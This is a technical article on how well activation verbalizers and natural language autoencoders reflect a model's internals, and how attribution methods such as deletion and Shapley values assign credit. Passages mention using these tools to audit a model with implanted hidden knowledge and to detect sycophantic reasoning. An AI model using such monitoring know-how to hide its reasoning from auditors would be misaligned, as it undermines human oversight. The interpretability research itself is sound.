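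Verbalizers such as activation oracles can answer largely from their own knowledge instead of the activations they are given. *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks* (2026) tested the public oracles for Qwen3, a family of Chinese models. When asked to predict the answer to an arithmetic problem from activations recorded before the answer, an oracle gave the same few numbers whatever the problem. On topics that Chinese models censor, the oracle's answers came mostly from knowledge it had gained in its original training. The researchers recommend running the oracle without activations as a standard check in future evaluations.

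Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025) made a similar comparison in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, using factual questions such as the currency of a country. A verbalizer given Llama 3.1 8B's activations answered 64 per cent correctly on average. The ordinary model, given only the original text, also scored 64 per cent. For a Mistral model, the score was 68 per cent with the text alone and 61 per cent with the verbalizer.

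They then trained a verbalizer on biographies of invented people with invented countries, foods and games. The target model had never learned these facts, so its activations couldn't contain them. Yet when the target processed text with the people's names, the verbalizer gave the invented facts in 12 to 45 per cent of cases, depending on the type of fact. Each type had at most ten possible values, so some correct answers may have been luck, but the verbalizer could only have learned the values from its own training.

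The no-activation control would not detect this kind of claim, because removing the activation also removes the person's name, which makes the claim less probable. Component removal might even produce a strong link between a latent for the name and a sentence about the person's favourite food. The sentence does depend on that latent, but the information about the food came from the verbalizer's weights.

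NLAs are especially open to this, because the verbalizer starts as a copy of the target and shares its knowledge. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) acknowledges that its experiments don't separate that shared knowledge from the content of the activation. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues audited a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that earlier researchers had trained on documents about a fictitious Oxford study. Their NLA's explanations sometimes named the study, although the NLA's own training data never mentioned it. They interpret this as the NLA bringing out the model's hidden knowledge, but they had started the NLA from the same altered model, so the verbalizer's weights already contained that knowledge. An auditor would want to find the study either way, but the name should be attributed to a latent only if it came from the activation.

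### Text inversion

The activation at one token retains much of the nearby text, so a verbalizer can also just reconstruct that text and describe it, which researchers call text inversion. If an explanation mentions Korea, the verbalizer may have detected what the target model was about to write, or it may have recovered the word "Korean" from a few tokens earlier.

Li and colleagues tested how much of the verbalizer's success inversion could explain. They trained a separate model to reconstruct the input text from Llama's activations, then had a language model answer questions from the reconstructed text alone. On questions about currencies, this method and the verbalizer, which received the activations directly, both scored 79 per cent. On questions about athletes' positions, this method scored 52 per cent and the verbalizer scored 66 per cent. Inversion could therefore explain all of the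 verbalizer's success on the currency questions and much of it on the position questions.

*Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks* used three tasks where recovering nearby text doesn't help, and the oracles scored at or near chance on all of them. One task was to recognise sycophantic reasoning. For that kind of task, Bauer and colleagues' comparison of "Yes" and "No" scores suggests that the oracles had more information than their answers showed. The oracles did better at identifying why a model had changed course in its reasoning. But when the researchers edited the reasoning, they found that the correct answers mostly restated keywords near the recorded token.

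Fraser-Taliente and colleagues see some inversion in NLAs, whose explanations occasionally quote the source word for word. Explanations have fewer than 500 tokens, so they can't reproduce the many longer training contexts in full. There is also evidence that explanations contain more than quotations. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) used models that other researchers had trained to hint at a secret word without saying it. The verbalizers, trained only on the original models, stated the word at 14 to 27 per cent of positions. Some of these may be guesses from the hints, but the verbalizers can't have copied the word, because the models never wrote it.

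Attribution will give a sentence produced by inversion high scores for latents that encode nearby words. Those scores are accurate, but they mainly reflect the source text, which we already have. A stricter comparison replaces the activation with one from a closely related text. Lek and colleagues use such pairs to evaluate explanations. For "Alice lent Bob a book" and "Bob lent Alice a book", they compare how well a judge answers "Who lent the book?" from each text's explanation. An explanation that only mentions lending and books scores zero. Over the first few hundred updates of reinforcement learning, the average difference in the log-probability of the correct answer rose from 0.6–1.1 to 1.2–2.4, so the explanations became more specific to their texts. For attribution, we can keep Alice's explanation fixed and insert Bob's activation. If a sentence stays just as probable, it reflects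 only what the two texts share.

### Whether the text follows changes to the activation

All of this assumes that subtracting something from an activation takes the corresponding meaning out of the text. Blasi Núñez and colleagues tested this assumption in October 2026 using word analogies, such as "man is to king as woman is to queen". They recorded the activations of single words in a short prompt and combined them:

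h(king) + h(woman) − h(man)

If the verbalizer handles such combinations consistently, its description should mention "queen". The researchers built 30,176 combinations from 573 word pairs and sampled four descriptions of each, using the released NLAs for four models. When activations were recorded at the word itself, between 80 and 87 per cent of the descriptions contained the target word. One of the added words appeared in 27 to 34 per cent of descriptions, and the other in 45 to 78 per cent. The subtracted word almost never appeared, although it was closely related to one of the added words.

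They also checked two other ways in which the target word might have entered the text. Descriptions that contained neither added word named the target even more often, 91 to 95 per cent of the time, so the verbalizer did not need to mention an added word first and then drift to a related one. To test whether a single added word could suggest the target by itself, as "Baghdad" suggests "Iraq", they looked at analogies where that word's activation alone never led to the target. The combination still did so in 77 to 82 per cent of descriptions.

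The descriptions depended heavily on which token's activation we recorded. A few tokens after the word, where the prompt names the next speaker, none of the words appeared in any model's descriptions. At the line break after that, the target appeared often again only for the largest model, Llama 3.3 70B. A component score close to zero may therefore mean only that we recorded the activation at a token where the verbalizer can't recover the content.

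These results are the best evidence so far that subtraction works as an intervention on verbalizers. However, they come from isolated words, and each subtraction removed a whole activation. Removing one of a hundred latents from an activation in the middle of a real document is a much smaller change. The experiment also measured whether a word appeared in newly generated text, so it doesn't show whether subtraction would make a particular sentence less probable.

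*SAEVerbalizer* gives examples with individual SAE latents, using a verbalizer trained to describe one direction at a time. Inserting two directions together at equal strength produced descriptions that combined their meanings. Directions for river names and overflowing gave "river overflow", and directions for enthusiasm and coffee gave "love of coffee". A phrase like "river overflow" should have high scores for both latents, because removing either would take away half its meaning.

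Reversing a direction did not produce the opposite meaning. For example, a direction described as "lessons learned" became "lesson plan" when its sign was flipped. This could be a problem when latents overlap, because a removal can then subtract more of a direction than the activation contains. The activation would then point slightly the other way along that direction, and a sentence on the same topic may remain probable. The examples were hand-picked, so they show that these effects are possible but not how common they are.

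### Matching claims to latents without removing anything

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that NLA claims generally agreed with active SAE features, but they did so without removing any activation components. In one case they gave Claude Opus 4.6 a sum whose answer was 491, along with a calculation tool rigged to return 492. Claude reported 491. The NLA explanations suggested that it had worked out the answer before using the tool, and SAE features for numbers ending in 91 were active while it processed the original problem.

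This agreement supports a claim's content but not its link to a particular latent, since the verbalizer may have taken the topic from the leftover e or from another latent. In the Korean example, matching by topic would link that latent equally to all three paragraphs, since all three mention Korea. Matches are also easy to find when a hundred latents are active and many stand for broad concepts. Counting how many claims match the latents from an unrelated text would be a useful control.

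For the sum, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also used gradients to estimate how SAE features affected Claude's answer. These estimates connect the features to the target model's output, not to the verbalizer's explanation. OpenAI researchers give a related warning on the company's alignment blog. They look for latents behind unwanted behaviour by comparing two versions of a model, and they point out that the latents that differ most need not cause the behaviour.

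### Building the link into the model

Another option is to design the verbalizer so that it can only receive named components. Huang, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Predictive Concept Decoders*, did this for a model that answers questions about Llama 3.1 8B's activations. An encoder first reduces the activation a at each token to a short list of concepts:

a′ = W₂ · TopK(W₁a + b)

Here W₁, W₂ and b are learned, and TopK keeps the 16 largest of 32,768 values and sets the rest to zero. The vector a′ is therefore a weighted sum of at most 16 learned directions, one for each concept, with no leftover. A second language model, the decoder, receives a′ and a question and writes the answer. It never receives a, so all the information it gets from the activation must come through those concepts. An attribution matrix for this system would need no row for e.

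The bottleneck can lose information. The researchers used several tricks to make Llama produce dangerous instructions and asked the decoder what Llama was thinking about. For one trick, removing the bottleneck at test time more than tripled how often the decoder recognised the harmful request, even though the decoder had never been trained on complete activations. But the bottleneck did little harm on questions about a user's age and gender after enough training.

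The earlier-text problem also remains. Huang and colleagues first train the system to predict the next 16 tokens of a text, and the decoder predicts each token from the concepts and the tokens before it. The decoder's later words can depend on its earlier ones, as they do in an NLA.

The complete list of concepts doesn't show which of them led to a given statement. When Llama refused harmful requests, the decoder gave legal liability as the reason about half the time. Huang and colleagues found a concept connected with legal matters among the most active in 48 of 50 cases, and take this as support for the decoder's claim. But a concept that is active in nearly every case can't explain why the decoder mentions liability in only half of them. Its description also begins "tokens like '.' and mentions of legal or formal contexts", so it may respond partly to full stops. Similarly, when Llama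 misjudged which of two decimals was larger, date-related concepts were active over 90 per cent of the time, while the decoder mentioned times and dates in about 30 per cent of its answers. Separate work had shown that suppressing Llama's date-related neurons corrects these errors, which is good evidence about Llama but not about the decoder. A test of the decoder would set a single concept's value to zero and rescore the answer that mentions liability or dates.

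## Removing explanation segments and rescoring the reconstruction

We can also fill in the attribution matrix from the explanation's side, by deleting segments and measuring how much the reconstruction suffers:

1. Run the reconstructor over the complete explanation z and save the reconstruction ĥ.
2. Delete segment j and run the reconstructor over the remaining text, which gives ĥ₋ⱼ.
3. Compare both reconstructions with the original activation h and with each other.
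4. Put the segment back and repeat with the next one.

The reconstructor doesn't sample, so the same text always produces the same vector and each deletion needs only one run. We can compare that vector with every component. For the Korean announcement and its three paragraphs, four runs fill all 303 cells, while removing components from the activation instead would take 102 runs.

### The loss of reconstruction quality

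Fraser-Taliente and colleagues scale all activations to length 1 before computing errors, and Blasi Núñez and colleagues do the same to the reconstructions. The squared error then depends only on the angle between the two vectors:

‖h − ĥ‖² = 2 − 2 cos(h, ĥ)

It is 0 if they point the same way, 2 if they are at right angles and 4 if they point in opposite directions. To score segment j, we divide the rise in this error by V, the same variance of the activations that FVE uses:

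Dⱼ = (‖h − ĥ₋ⱼ‖² − ‖h − ĥ‖²) / V

Averaging Dⱼ over many explanations gives the FVE lost by deleting a given kind of segment, such as the last paragraph. Within a single explanation, V is a fixed scale, so it doesn't affect the ranking of the segments.

Suppose V is 0.8 and the complete explanation leaves an error of 0.20, giving an FVE of 0.75. If the error rises to 0.24 without the first paragraph, 0.216 without the second and 0.44 without the third, the paragraphs score 0.05, 0.02 and 0.30. These scores add up to 0.37, about half of 0.75. One reason is that the paragraphs repeat each other's Korean content. Another is that the reconstructor may not produce the average activation from an empty text, so the FVE without any paragraphs may not be 0. A score can also be negative, because deleting a misleading segment may improve the reconstruction.

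A segment can be informative and still score zero. Lek and colleagues give an example with four equally likely activations that point up, down, left and right. A sentence saying that the activation is horizontal rules out two of them. But left and right average to zero, so the best single prediction still has an expected error of 2, the same as without the sentence. In general, the lowest error that any reconstructor can expect after receiving z is

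2 − 2‖μ(z)‖

where μ(z) is the average of the activations that could have led to z, weighted by their probability. Information that doesn't change this average earns no credit. Lek and colleagues' alternative, Flow-NLA, gives the reconstructor a noisy copy of the activation as well as the explanation, and trains it to remove the noise. The noisy copy can help to decide between left and right, so the sentence becomes useful.

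### Where in the activation a segment counts

Dⱼ measures how much a segment matters to the reconstruction, but not which components it conveys. For that we use the change in the reconstructed vector, Δⱼ = ĥ − ĥ₋ⱼ, and project it onto each component's direction:

pᵢⱼ = dᵢ · Δⱼ

Here dᵢ has length 1, and a positive value means that the segment moved the reconstruction towards dᵢ. Some movement along any direction will occur by chance. In 4,096 dimensions, the projection of Δⱼ onto a random direction is typically about 1/64 of the length of Δⱼ, so a Δⱼ of length 0.5 would give a projection of about 0.008.

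The projections also show how the loss divides among the components. Since ĥ and ĥ₋ⱼ both have length 1, the rise in error simplifies to

‖h − ĥ₋ⱼ‖² − ‖h − ĥ‖² = 2h · Δⱼ

We can then replace h by its sum of components:

Dⱼ = (2/V)(b · Δⱼ + a₁p₁ⱼ + a₂p₂ⱼ + … + aₘpₘⱼ + e · Δⱼ)

where we have divided b, e and the weights aᵢ by the activation's original length. Each column of the matrix now adds up exactly to the FVE that deleting the segment costs. With made-up numbers, the Korean example might look like this:

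| Component | Paragraph 1 | Paragraph 2 | Paragraph 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Korean topics | 0.020 | 0.006 | 0.040 |
| Universities | 0.015 | 0.004 | 0.005 |
| Promotion | 0.005 | 0.012 | 0.005 |
| Final phrase | 0.002 | −0.001 | 0.170 |
| Everything else, including b and e | 0.008 | −0.001 | 0.080 |
| Total loss of FVE | 0.050 | 0.020 | 0.300 |

The third paragraph matters mostly because it conveys the final phrase. In this example it also contributes more to the Korean direction than the first paragraph does, although removing the Korean component from the activation affected the first paragraph most. The verbalizer may depend on that component mainly at the start of the explanation, while the reconstructor takes its Korean content mainly from the end.

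The raw projections pᵢⱼ are also worth keeping because they show what an invented name added to the reconstruction. For example, deleting "Loyola" might move the reconstruction along a direction for Catholic colleges, even if the activation contains nothing along that direction. The component's weight aᵢ and its cell in the table would then both be 0, but pᵢⱼ would still record the change.

SAE directions overlap, so projections onto them do too. Suppose the directions for Korean language and Korean culture have a cosine of 0.8, and deleting a sentence moves the reconstruction by 0.1, exactly along the language direction. The projection onto the culture direction is then 0.08, although the sentence wasn't about culture. If we add the two projections, we count most of the change twice. The total Dⱼ is still correct, because the weights aᵢ come from a sum that reproduces h exactly, but we can't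 treat the individual cells as separate effects.

We can instead fit both directions to Δⱼ at once by least squares. With projections p₁ and p₂ and a cosine of ρ, the fitted amounts are

c₁ = (p₁ − ρp₂) / (1 − ρ²)

c₂ = (p₂ − ρp₁) / (1 − ρ²)

In the example, this gives the correct amounts, 0.1 for language and 0 for culture. But the fit becomes unstable when directions are nearly parallel. At a cosine of 0.98, projections of 0.100 and 0.098 give all the credit to the first direction. If the second projection is 0.103, the fitted amounts become −0.02 and 0.13, and the credit moves to the second direction. It's safer to merge such directions into one component and report a single score.

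The LessWrong post *fixing rewards for nla to reduce confabulation* splits an NLA's reconstruction score by direction, though for whole explanations rather than individual segments. It separates out a small subspace that Anthropic researchers had identified as easy to verbalise, which holds 6 to 7 per cent of an activation's squared length. The score inside this subspace was almost at its maximum when reinforcement learning began, and about 95 per cent of the later improvement came from outside it. An attribution limited to directions with obvious verbal meanings could therefore miss most of what the reconstructor learns to recover.

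### What no segment accounts for

Deleting segments can only assign credit for variance that the full explanation's reconstruction captures. The released NLA for Qwen2.5-7B has an FVE of 0.752, according to its model card, *nla-qwen2.5-7b-L20-av*, so about a quarter of the variance cannot be attributed to any segment.

We can find the components missing from the reconstruction by comparing dᵢ · h with dᵢ · ĥ. If a component is strong in the activation but absent from the reconstruction, its whole row will be close to zero. The explanation may not mention the component, or it may mention it in words from which the reconstructor recovers nothing. We can distinguish these cases by removing the component from the activation and rescoring the text. If the explanation does mention the component, the probability of some sentence would drop sharply.

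### Deleting and replacing single claims

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues deleted claims from explanations generated by their NLA for Claude Opus 4.6, using source texts that resembled ordinary training data. Claude Haiku 4.5 judged whether each claim was true, false but related to the text, or false and unrelated. Deleting true claims worsened the reconstruction most on average, and deleting related false claims worsened it more than deleting unrelated ones. The differences were noisy, so they consider the reconstructor only a weak check on any single claim.

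False claims can help the reconstruction because they are often close to the truth. The explanation of the Korean text named a historical source that the text didn't mention, but the name still points towards Korean history. Šekrst and Geld argue that the experiment measures this closeness. If the reconstructor responded to truth, they say, related and unrelated false claims should score the same. On their account, true claims score highest only because they are usually the closest. This account fits the results, and it also fits the finding in *How robust are natural language autoencoders* that an NLA can reconstruct almost as well when 99.3 per cent of its statements are implausible. All the deleted claims were about the source text, so the experiment doesn't show how claims about the model's reasoning would score.

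Dingeto replaced claims with false alternatives and found much smaller effects. The test used 1,517 specific claims from explanations that the released Qwen2.5-7B NLA generated for web text. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, complete explanations scored 0.84. Replacing a claim lowered the score by more than 0.02 for 4.2 per cent of claims, and by more than 0.05 for only 2.1 per cent.

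These figures probably understate how many claims matter. Dingeto appended possible topics to explanations and ranked them by reconstruction, but this recovered a topic known to be in the activation only 28 per cent of the time. Replacement is also a milder change than deletion. Replacing "Korean" with "Japanese" still leaves a description of an Asian language programme at a university, so the reconstructor may produce nearly the same vector.

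*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* tested how well the reconstructor separates true accounts from false ones that differ in one or two claims. For each of about 95 conversations per model, a language model wrote a true account and several false versions. The reconstructor turned these accounts and the NLA's explanation into vectors, and the test ranked the accounts by their similarity to the explanation. On a scale where 0 is the result with mismatched evidence and 100 is a perfect ranking, the rankings scored about 18 for Qwen2.5-7B and at most 28 for Gemma 3 12B. After paraphrasing, they were no longer significantly better than with mismatched evidence.

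Masking many words at once lowers the score much more than replacing a single claim, which rarely matters. When Dingeto masked all the content words in the Qwen explanations, only 4 per cent of the score remained. Masking the function words, such as "the" and "of", left 85 per cent, and a paraphrase left 89 per cent. The score therefore depends on the content words as a group, and a reader who saw only a table of single-claim scores could wrongly conclude that almost nothing in the explanation is important.

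*fixing rewards for nla to reduce confabulation* seems at first to contradict Dingeto. Its author trained an NLA for Qwen 3.6-27B and rewrote 400 of its explanations in two ways. Replacing the names, numbers and quotations with others of the same kind lowered FVE by 0.219 on average, about half the NLA's total FVE. Rewriting the topics and style while keeping the specific details lowered it by only 0.072. For Anthropic's released NLAs, the losses were 0.394 and 0.103. Yet about 90 per cent of the specific details in the author's NLA explanations had no support in the source text.

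The main difference is that this experiment changed all the details together, while Dingeto's edits changed one claim and left the rest of the explanation to indicate the topic. Some swaps also changed the subject. In one explanation, Bing Maps became Stripe Payment and the city of Redmond became Austin, and FVE fell by 0.89. The reconstructor may have used "Bing Maps" mainly as a sign that the text was about maps and software, in which case the swap would have removed part of the general topic along with the name.

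Dingeto also tried masking a claim by replacing its words with a neutral filler, which doesn't require a second model to generate a false alternative. Masking identified almost the same claims as important (agreement of 0.997, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect), so it is a practical choice when deleting a claim would leave an ungrammatical sentence.

### Which paragraph or sentence matters most

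Experiments with larger segments give clearer results, but two of them disagree. In the first, an independent experimenter used the released NLA for Gemma 3 12B to generate explanations for 40,000 random tokens, half from pretraining texts and half from chats. The third and last paragraph of these explanations nearly always describes the final token. Removing it raised the reconstruction error much more than removing the first two paragraphs together, which raised the error only a little.

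The experimenter interprets this to mean that the final token determines much of the activation. Whole-word tokens were easy to reconstruct, while spaces and punctuation, which occur in all kinds of text, were hard. But the third paragraph is also closest to the end of the reconstructor's prompt, where the reconstruction is produced, so its position might help. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that shuffling the points in their Claude NLAs' explanations reduced FVE only slightly, which suggests that content matters more than position. Shuffling the paragraphs of the Gemma explanations before deleting one would test the effect of position directly.

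The experimenter also replaced paragraphs with fixed ones from a randomly chosen explanation, which was consistently worse than deleting them. Substitution removes correct information and also adds wrong information. If deletion lowers FVE by 0.30 and substitution lowers it by 0.45, the extra 0.15 comes from the new text and isn't part of the original paragraph's contribution. Deletion is therefore the better baseline, even though it gives the reconstructor an unusually short explanation.

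The second experiment, *NLA Thought Anchors*, found that the first sentence of the explanation mattered most. It used the released NLA for Qwen2.5-7B and activations recorded while the model answered GSM8K maths problems. Its method comes from *Thought Anchors* (Bogdan, Macar and colleagues, 2025), which studied the written reasoning of language models. *Thought Anchors* replaces a sentence with a newly sampled one, lets the model regenerate everything after it, and measures how often the final answer changes. The NLA experiment used 40 samples and a similarity threshold of 0.8 to decide whether a new sentence differed from the original. It measured the reconstruction error and whether the explanation contained the answer to the problem.

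The first sentence had the most influence on both outcomes. The results are less clear for problems that Qwen answered wrongly, because the write-up says in one place that importance was more evenly spread and in another that it was greatest for the last sentence. Checking whether an explanation contains the answer can also give false positives. In the published data, *NLA thought Anchors*, one problem has the answer 3, and an explanation containing "7+3=" counts as including it. These false positives don't affect the reconstruction results.

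The same experimenter also deleted every mention of the final answer from the explanations. For activations at the marker just before the answer, this harmed reconstruction more when Qwen had answered correctly than when it had answered wrongly. For activations at the answer's first digit, the effect was about the same in both cases. The importance of a phrase can therefore depend on which of two neighbouring tokens we take the activation from.

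### Why the two results disagree

The experiments differ in model, texts, token and method, and the difference in method alone could reverse the ranking. Deletion removes a sentence, while resampling replaces it with another that the verbalizer might write for the same activation. The last sentence normally describes the final token, and most of its replacements will too. Resampling it therefore changes the reconstruction little, even if the reconstructor depends heavily on that sentence.

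Resampling the first sentence also changes everything after it. Suppose the first sentence calls the source a maths problem and its replacement calls it a forum post. The later sentences may now describe a forum post too, and the first sentence gets the credit for the whole change. Made-up losses of FVE show how this could reverse the ranking for one explanation and one reconstructor:

| Sentence | Loss when deleted | Loss when resampled |
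| --- | --- | --- |
| First: kind of document | 0.05 | 0.15 |
| Last: final token | 0.30 | 0.02 |

The published Qwen data, which include a reconstruction from each sentence by itself, offer some support for this account. In seven explanations of one problem, recorded at the answer's first digit, the first sentence alone gave a lower cosine with the original activation than any other sentence. It averaged 0.61, while the last sentence averaged 0.83 and was the best in six of the seven. The first sentences were generic, such as "Structured math format with numbered steps". The sample is small, but the pattern is much closer to the Gemma result than the write-up's headline finding is.

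The choice of texts and tokens probably matters as well. Random tokens differ greatly from each other, so a paragraph that identifies the token gives the reconstructor a lot of information. The maths activations all came from the end of a solution, where many explanations will describe the final token in similar terms.

The beginning and end of an explanation could both be important, because the warm-start prompt asks Claude to start with the features that best predict the next tokens and to leave the final token for last. The released Gemma and Qwen NLAs may have retained this ordering to different degrees. Deleting each sentence in turn from the 40 explanations per problem in the Qwen data would show how much of the disagreement comes from the method, and require only the reconstructor.

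### Adding one line at a time

We can also start with no segments and add them in order, instead of removing them from a complete explanation. *NLA v3*, an interactive explorer for Qwen2.5-7B, does this for any token the user selects. The verbalizer writes a list of short lines, and bars show the FVE the reconstructor reaches with the first line, the first two, and so on.

During reinforcement learning, this verbalizer's developer cut its explanations off after a random number of tokens, between 1 and 120. The reconstructor often didn't receive the end of an explanation, so the verbalizer learned to put the most useful content first. *NLA ordered-features* applies the same idea to Qwen3-8B, with about ten features in order of importance. Its reconstructor trained alongside the verbalizer on incomplete explanations, so its scores for partial texts are easier to trust than those of a standard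 NLA.

The explorer also lets the user add a known direction to the activation, such as one for sycophancy or the colour yellow. The trait typically appears in the list when the added vector is about 0.3 times as long as the activation, and reaches the first line when they are about equally long. If the added vector is at right angles to the activation, a relative length of 0.3 makes it about 8 per cent of the squared length of their sum. A weaker component might not get a line, although three hand-picked directions can't establish a general threshold.

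The contribution of line k is the increase in FVE when we add it:

gₖ = FVE(lines 1 to k) − FVE(lines 1 to k−1)

Unlike deletion scores, these increases always add up to the difference between the complete explanation and an empty one. But they depend on the order. Suppose that line A alone reaches an FVE of 0.50, line B alone reaches 0.48, both together reach 0.55, and an empty explanation has an FVE of 0:

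| Line | Added first | Added second | Deleted from the pair |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 0.50 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| B | 0.48 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

A appears ten times as important as B when it comes first, but B appears about seven times as important as A when the order is reversed. The explorer measures the lines only in the order the verbalizer wrote them, so a tall first bar is partly due to the line's position. Both lines score low under deletion because it treats each line as if it came last. Averaging each line's contribution over all possible orders gives its Shapley value.

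## Sharing credit among overlapping parts with Shapley values

Parts of an activation can overlap, just as lines of an explanation can. Suppose a verbalizer writes that a text is about Korea, and the activation contains one latent for the Korean language and another for Korean culture. Either latent alone raises the claim's log-probability by 4 units, and adding the other raises it no further. A third latent, for universities, always adds 1 unit, so the three together raise it by 5.

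If we remove either the language latent or the culture latent, the other still supplies all 4 units. Occlusion therefore gives the three latents 0, 0 and 1, so only the university latent gets credit for the claim about Korea. If the claim instead gains its 4 units only when both Korean latents are present, removing either one loses all 4. Occlusion then gives 4, 4 and 1, which add up to 9 although there are only 5 units to share.

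| Latent | Occlusion, if either Korean latent is enough | Occlusion, if both are needed | Shapley value in both cases |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Korean language | 0 | 4 | 2 |
| Korean culture | 0 | 4 | 2 |
| Universities | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Total | 1 | 9 | 5 |

Adding one latent to an otherwise empty activation has the opposite error. Each Korean latent scores 4 if either is enough and 0 if both are needed. *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (2026) describes the same asymmetry inside networks, where restoring any one of several components that carry the same signal can recover the output, but removing one may have little effect.

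Trained models contain such overlaps. When GPT-2 small has to complete a sentence with "Mary" instead of "John", three attention heads help it choose the right name. *Conditional Co-Ablation* found that removing all three changed the model's preference for "Mary" by only 0.28, from an original 2.57, because eight backup heads took over. Removing the three heads and their backups together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of the individual removals. The paper also proves that a fully dormant backup can be indistinguishable from an irrelevant component if we only test components one at a time. But backups usually compensate only in part. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) cites a measured compensation rate of about 70 per cent, so a part with a backup is more likely to have a low occlusion score than one of exactly zero.

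### The average over all orders

A part's Shapley value is its average contribution over every order in which we could add the parts. The Korean language latent comes before the culture latent in half of all orders. If either latent is enough on its own, the language latent contributes 4 in those orders and 0 in the rest, so its average is 2. If both are needed, it contributes 4 only when it comes second, so its average is again 2.

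Let v(S) be the score when we keep only the parts in the set S, and let n be the number of parts. The contribution of part i to S is v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S), where S ∪ {i} means S with i added. There are |S|! ways to arrange the parts of S before i, and (n − |S| − 1)! ways to arrange the others after it. Dividing by the total number of orders, n!, gives the weight of S:

w(S) = |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!

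φᵢ = Σ w(S) [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

The sum runs over every set S that doesn't contain i, including the empty one.

Occlusion is one term of this sum. When S contains all the other parts, the bracket is the drop in the score from removing i, and its weight is 1/n. Boetius, Bassan and colleagues (2026), in *Verified SHAP*, write the weights in a form that shows how the rest is distributed:

w(S) = 1 / (n × number of sets of size |S| without i)

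Every size of S therefore gets the same total weight, 1/n. The occlusion score has a weight of one third in the Shapley value when there are three paragraphs, and less than 1 per cent when there are a hundred latents and the leftover e. The two methods give a part the same score if it contributes the same amount to every combination.

Lloyd Shapley proved in 1953 that this is the only rule with the following four properties, or axioms, which Sarpong and Commey (2026) set out in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*:

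- Efficiency: the scores add up to v(all parts) − v(no parts). For paragraphs, this is the FVE of the complete explanation minus that of an empty one. For latents, it is the segment's log-probability given the complete activation minus its log-probability given only the constant b, which remains after we remove every latent and e.
- Symmetry: two parts that contribute equally to every combination get the same score, like the two Korean latents.
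- Null player: a part that never changes the score gets 0. In an NLA, few latents will meet this condition exactly, because of the rescaling after each removal.
- Additivity: if we add two value functions together, the Shapley values add up too, and multiplying a value function by a constant multiplies the values. A latent's score for a paragraph is therefore the sum of its scores for the paragraph's sentences, as long as we measure total log-probability.

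Sarpong and Commey also sketch why no other rule satisfies these conditions. We can write any value function as a weighted sum of simple ones, each of which equals 1 if every part in a particular group is present and 0 otherwise. In a simple function, parts outside the group never change the value, so they get 0. The parts inside are interchangeable, so efficiency and symmetry give each an equal share of the 1. Additivity then determines each part's credit for the whole sum.

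If either Korean latent is enough on its own, the weights are 4 for language, 4 for culture, −4 for the two together and 1 for universities. The language latent gets a Shapley value of 4 − 4/2 = 2. If both are needed, the only nonzero weights are 4 for the pair and 1 for universities, and the language latent again gets 4/2 = 2.

### Three paragraphs worked through

For a small number of segments, we can compute Shapley values by hand. Suppose the reconstructor reaches the following FVE with different paragraphs of an explanation:

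| Paragraphs kept | FVE |
| --- | --- |
| None | 0 |
| 1 | 0.15 |
| 2 | 0.20 |
| 3 | 0.55 |
| 1 and 2 | 0.25 |
| 1 and 3 | 0.60 |
| 2 and 3 | 0.65 |
| All | 0.70 |

There are six possible orders. In the order 2, 3, 1, for example, paragraph 2 raises the FVE from 0 to 0.20, paragraph 3 raises it to 0.65, and paragraph 1 adds the last 0.05.

| Order | Paragraph 1 | Paragraph 2 | Paragraph 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
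| 1, 2, 3 | 0.15 | 0.10 | 0.45 |
| 1, 3, 2 | 0.15 | 0.10 | 0.45 |
| 2, 1, 3 | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.45 |
| 2, 3, 1 | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.45 |
| 3, 1, 2 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.55 |
| 3, 2, 1 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.55 |
| Average (Shapley value) | 0.083 | 0.133 | 0.483 |
| Deletion from the full text | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.45 |

The Shapley values add up to 0.70, the FVE of the full explanation, while the deletion scores add up to only 0.60. We would get these FVEs if the paragraphs had content of their own worth 0.05, 0.10 and 0.45, plus shared content worth 0.10 that any one of them could convey, such as the Korean topic. Deleting one paragraph never loses the shared content, so the deletion scores leave out its 0.10. Testing each paragraph alone counts the shared content three times, so those scores add up to 0.90. The Shapley values split the 0.10 equally, giving each paragraph about 0.033.

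Both methods rank the paragraphs the same way here, but the third is nine times as important as the first by deletion and about six times as important by Shapley value. The ranking could also change if two paragraphs shared much more content with each other than with the remaining one.

The Banzhaf value is another average, which weights every combination equally instead of every size. For these paragraphs it is 0.075, 0.125 and 0.475, which add up to 0.675. It satisfies the other three axioms but not efficiency, so we couldn't describe its scores as shares of the explanation's FVE.

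### One set of runs for the whole matrix

Because Shapley values are additive, the score can be a whole vector instead of a single number. Let ĥ(S) be the reconstruction from the segments in S. The Shapley vector of segment j is

Φⱼ = Σ w(S) [ĥ(S ∪ {j}) − ĥ(S)]

and its projection onto a component's direction, dᵢ · Φⱼ, is the Shapley value of segment j for that component. A projection is a weighted sum of the vector's numbers, so we get the same result whether we project every reconstruction first or average the vectors first.

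Three paragraphs have eight subsets, so eight runs of the reconstructor fill all 303 cells of the matrix for the Korean announcement. If we add components later, we can project the same vectors onto them without running the model again.

Suppose an explanation has three paragraphs, any one of which moves the reconstruction by 0.12 along the direction for Korean topics, and adding the others moves it no further. Only the third paragraph moves it along the direction for the final phrase, by 0.30. For the Korean direction, deleting each paragraph in turn gives 0, 0 and 0, while the Shapley values are 0.04 each. For the final phrase, both methods give 0, 0 and 0.30. If an explanation repeats its main topic in every paragraph, deletion can therefore give a row of zeros for that topic even though the reconstruction contains it.

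The cells also account for the FVE. The formula we used for deletion still holds with Φⱼ in place of Δⱼ, so segment j's Shapley value for FVE is

φⱼ = (2/V) h · Φⱼ

We can divide it among the components as before. If the reconstructions had different lengths, the error would no longer be linear in ĥ, so we'd compute the FVE for each subset before averaging, using the same eight runs.

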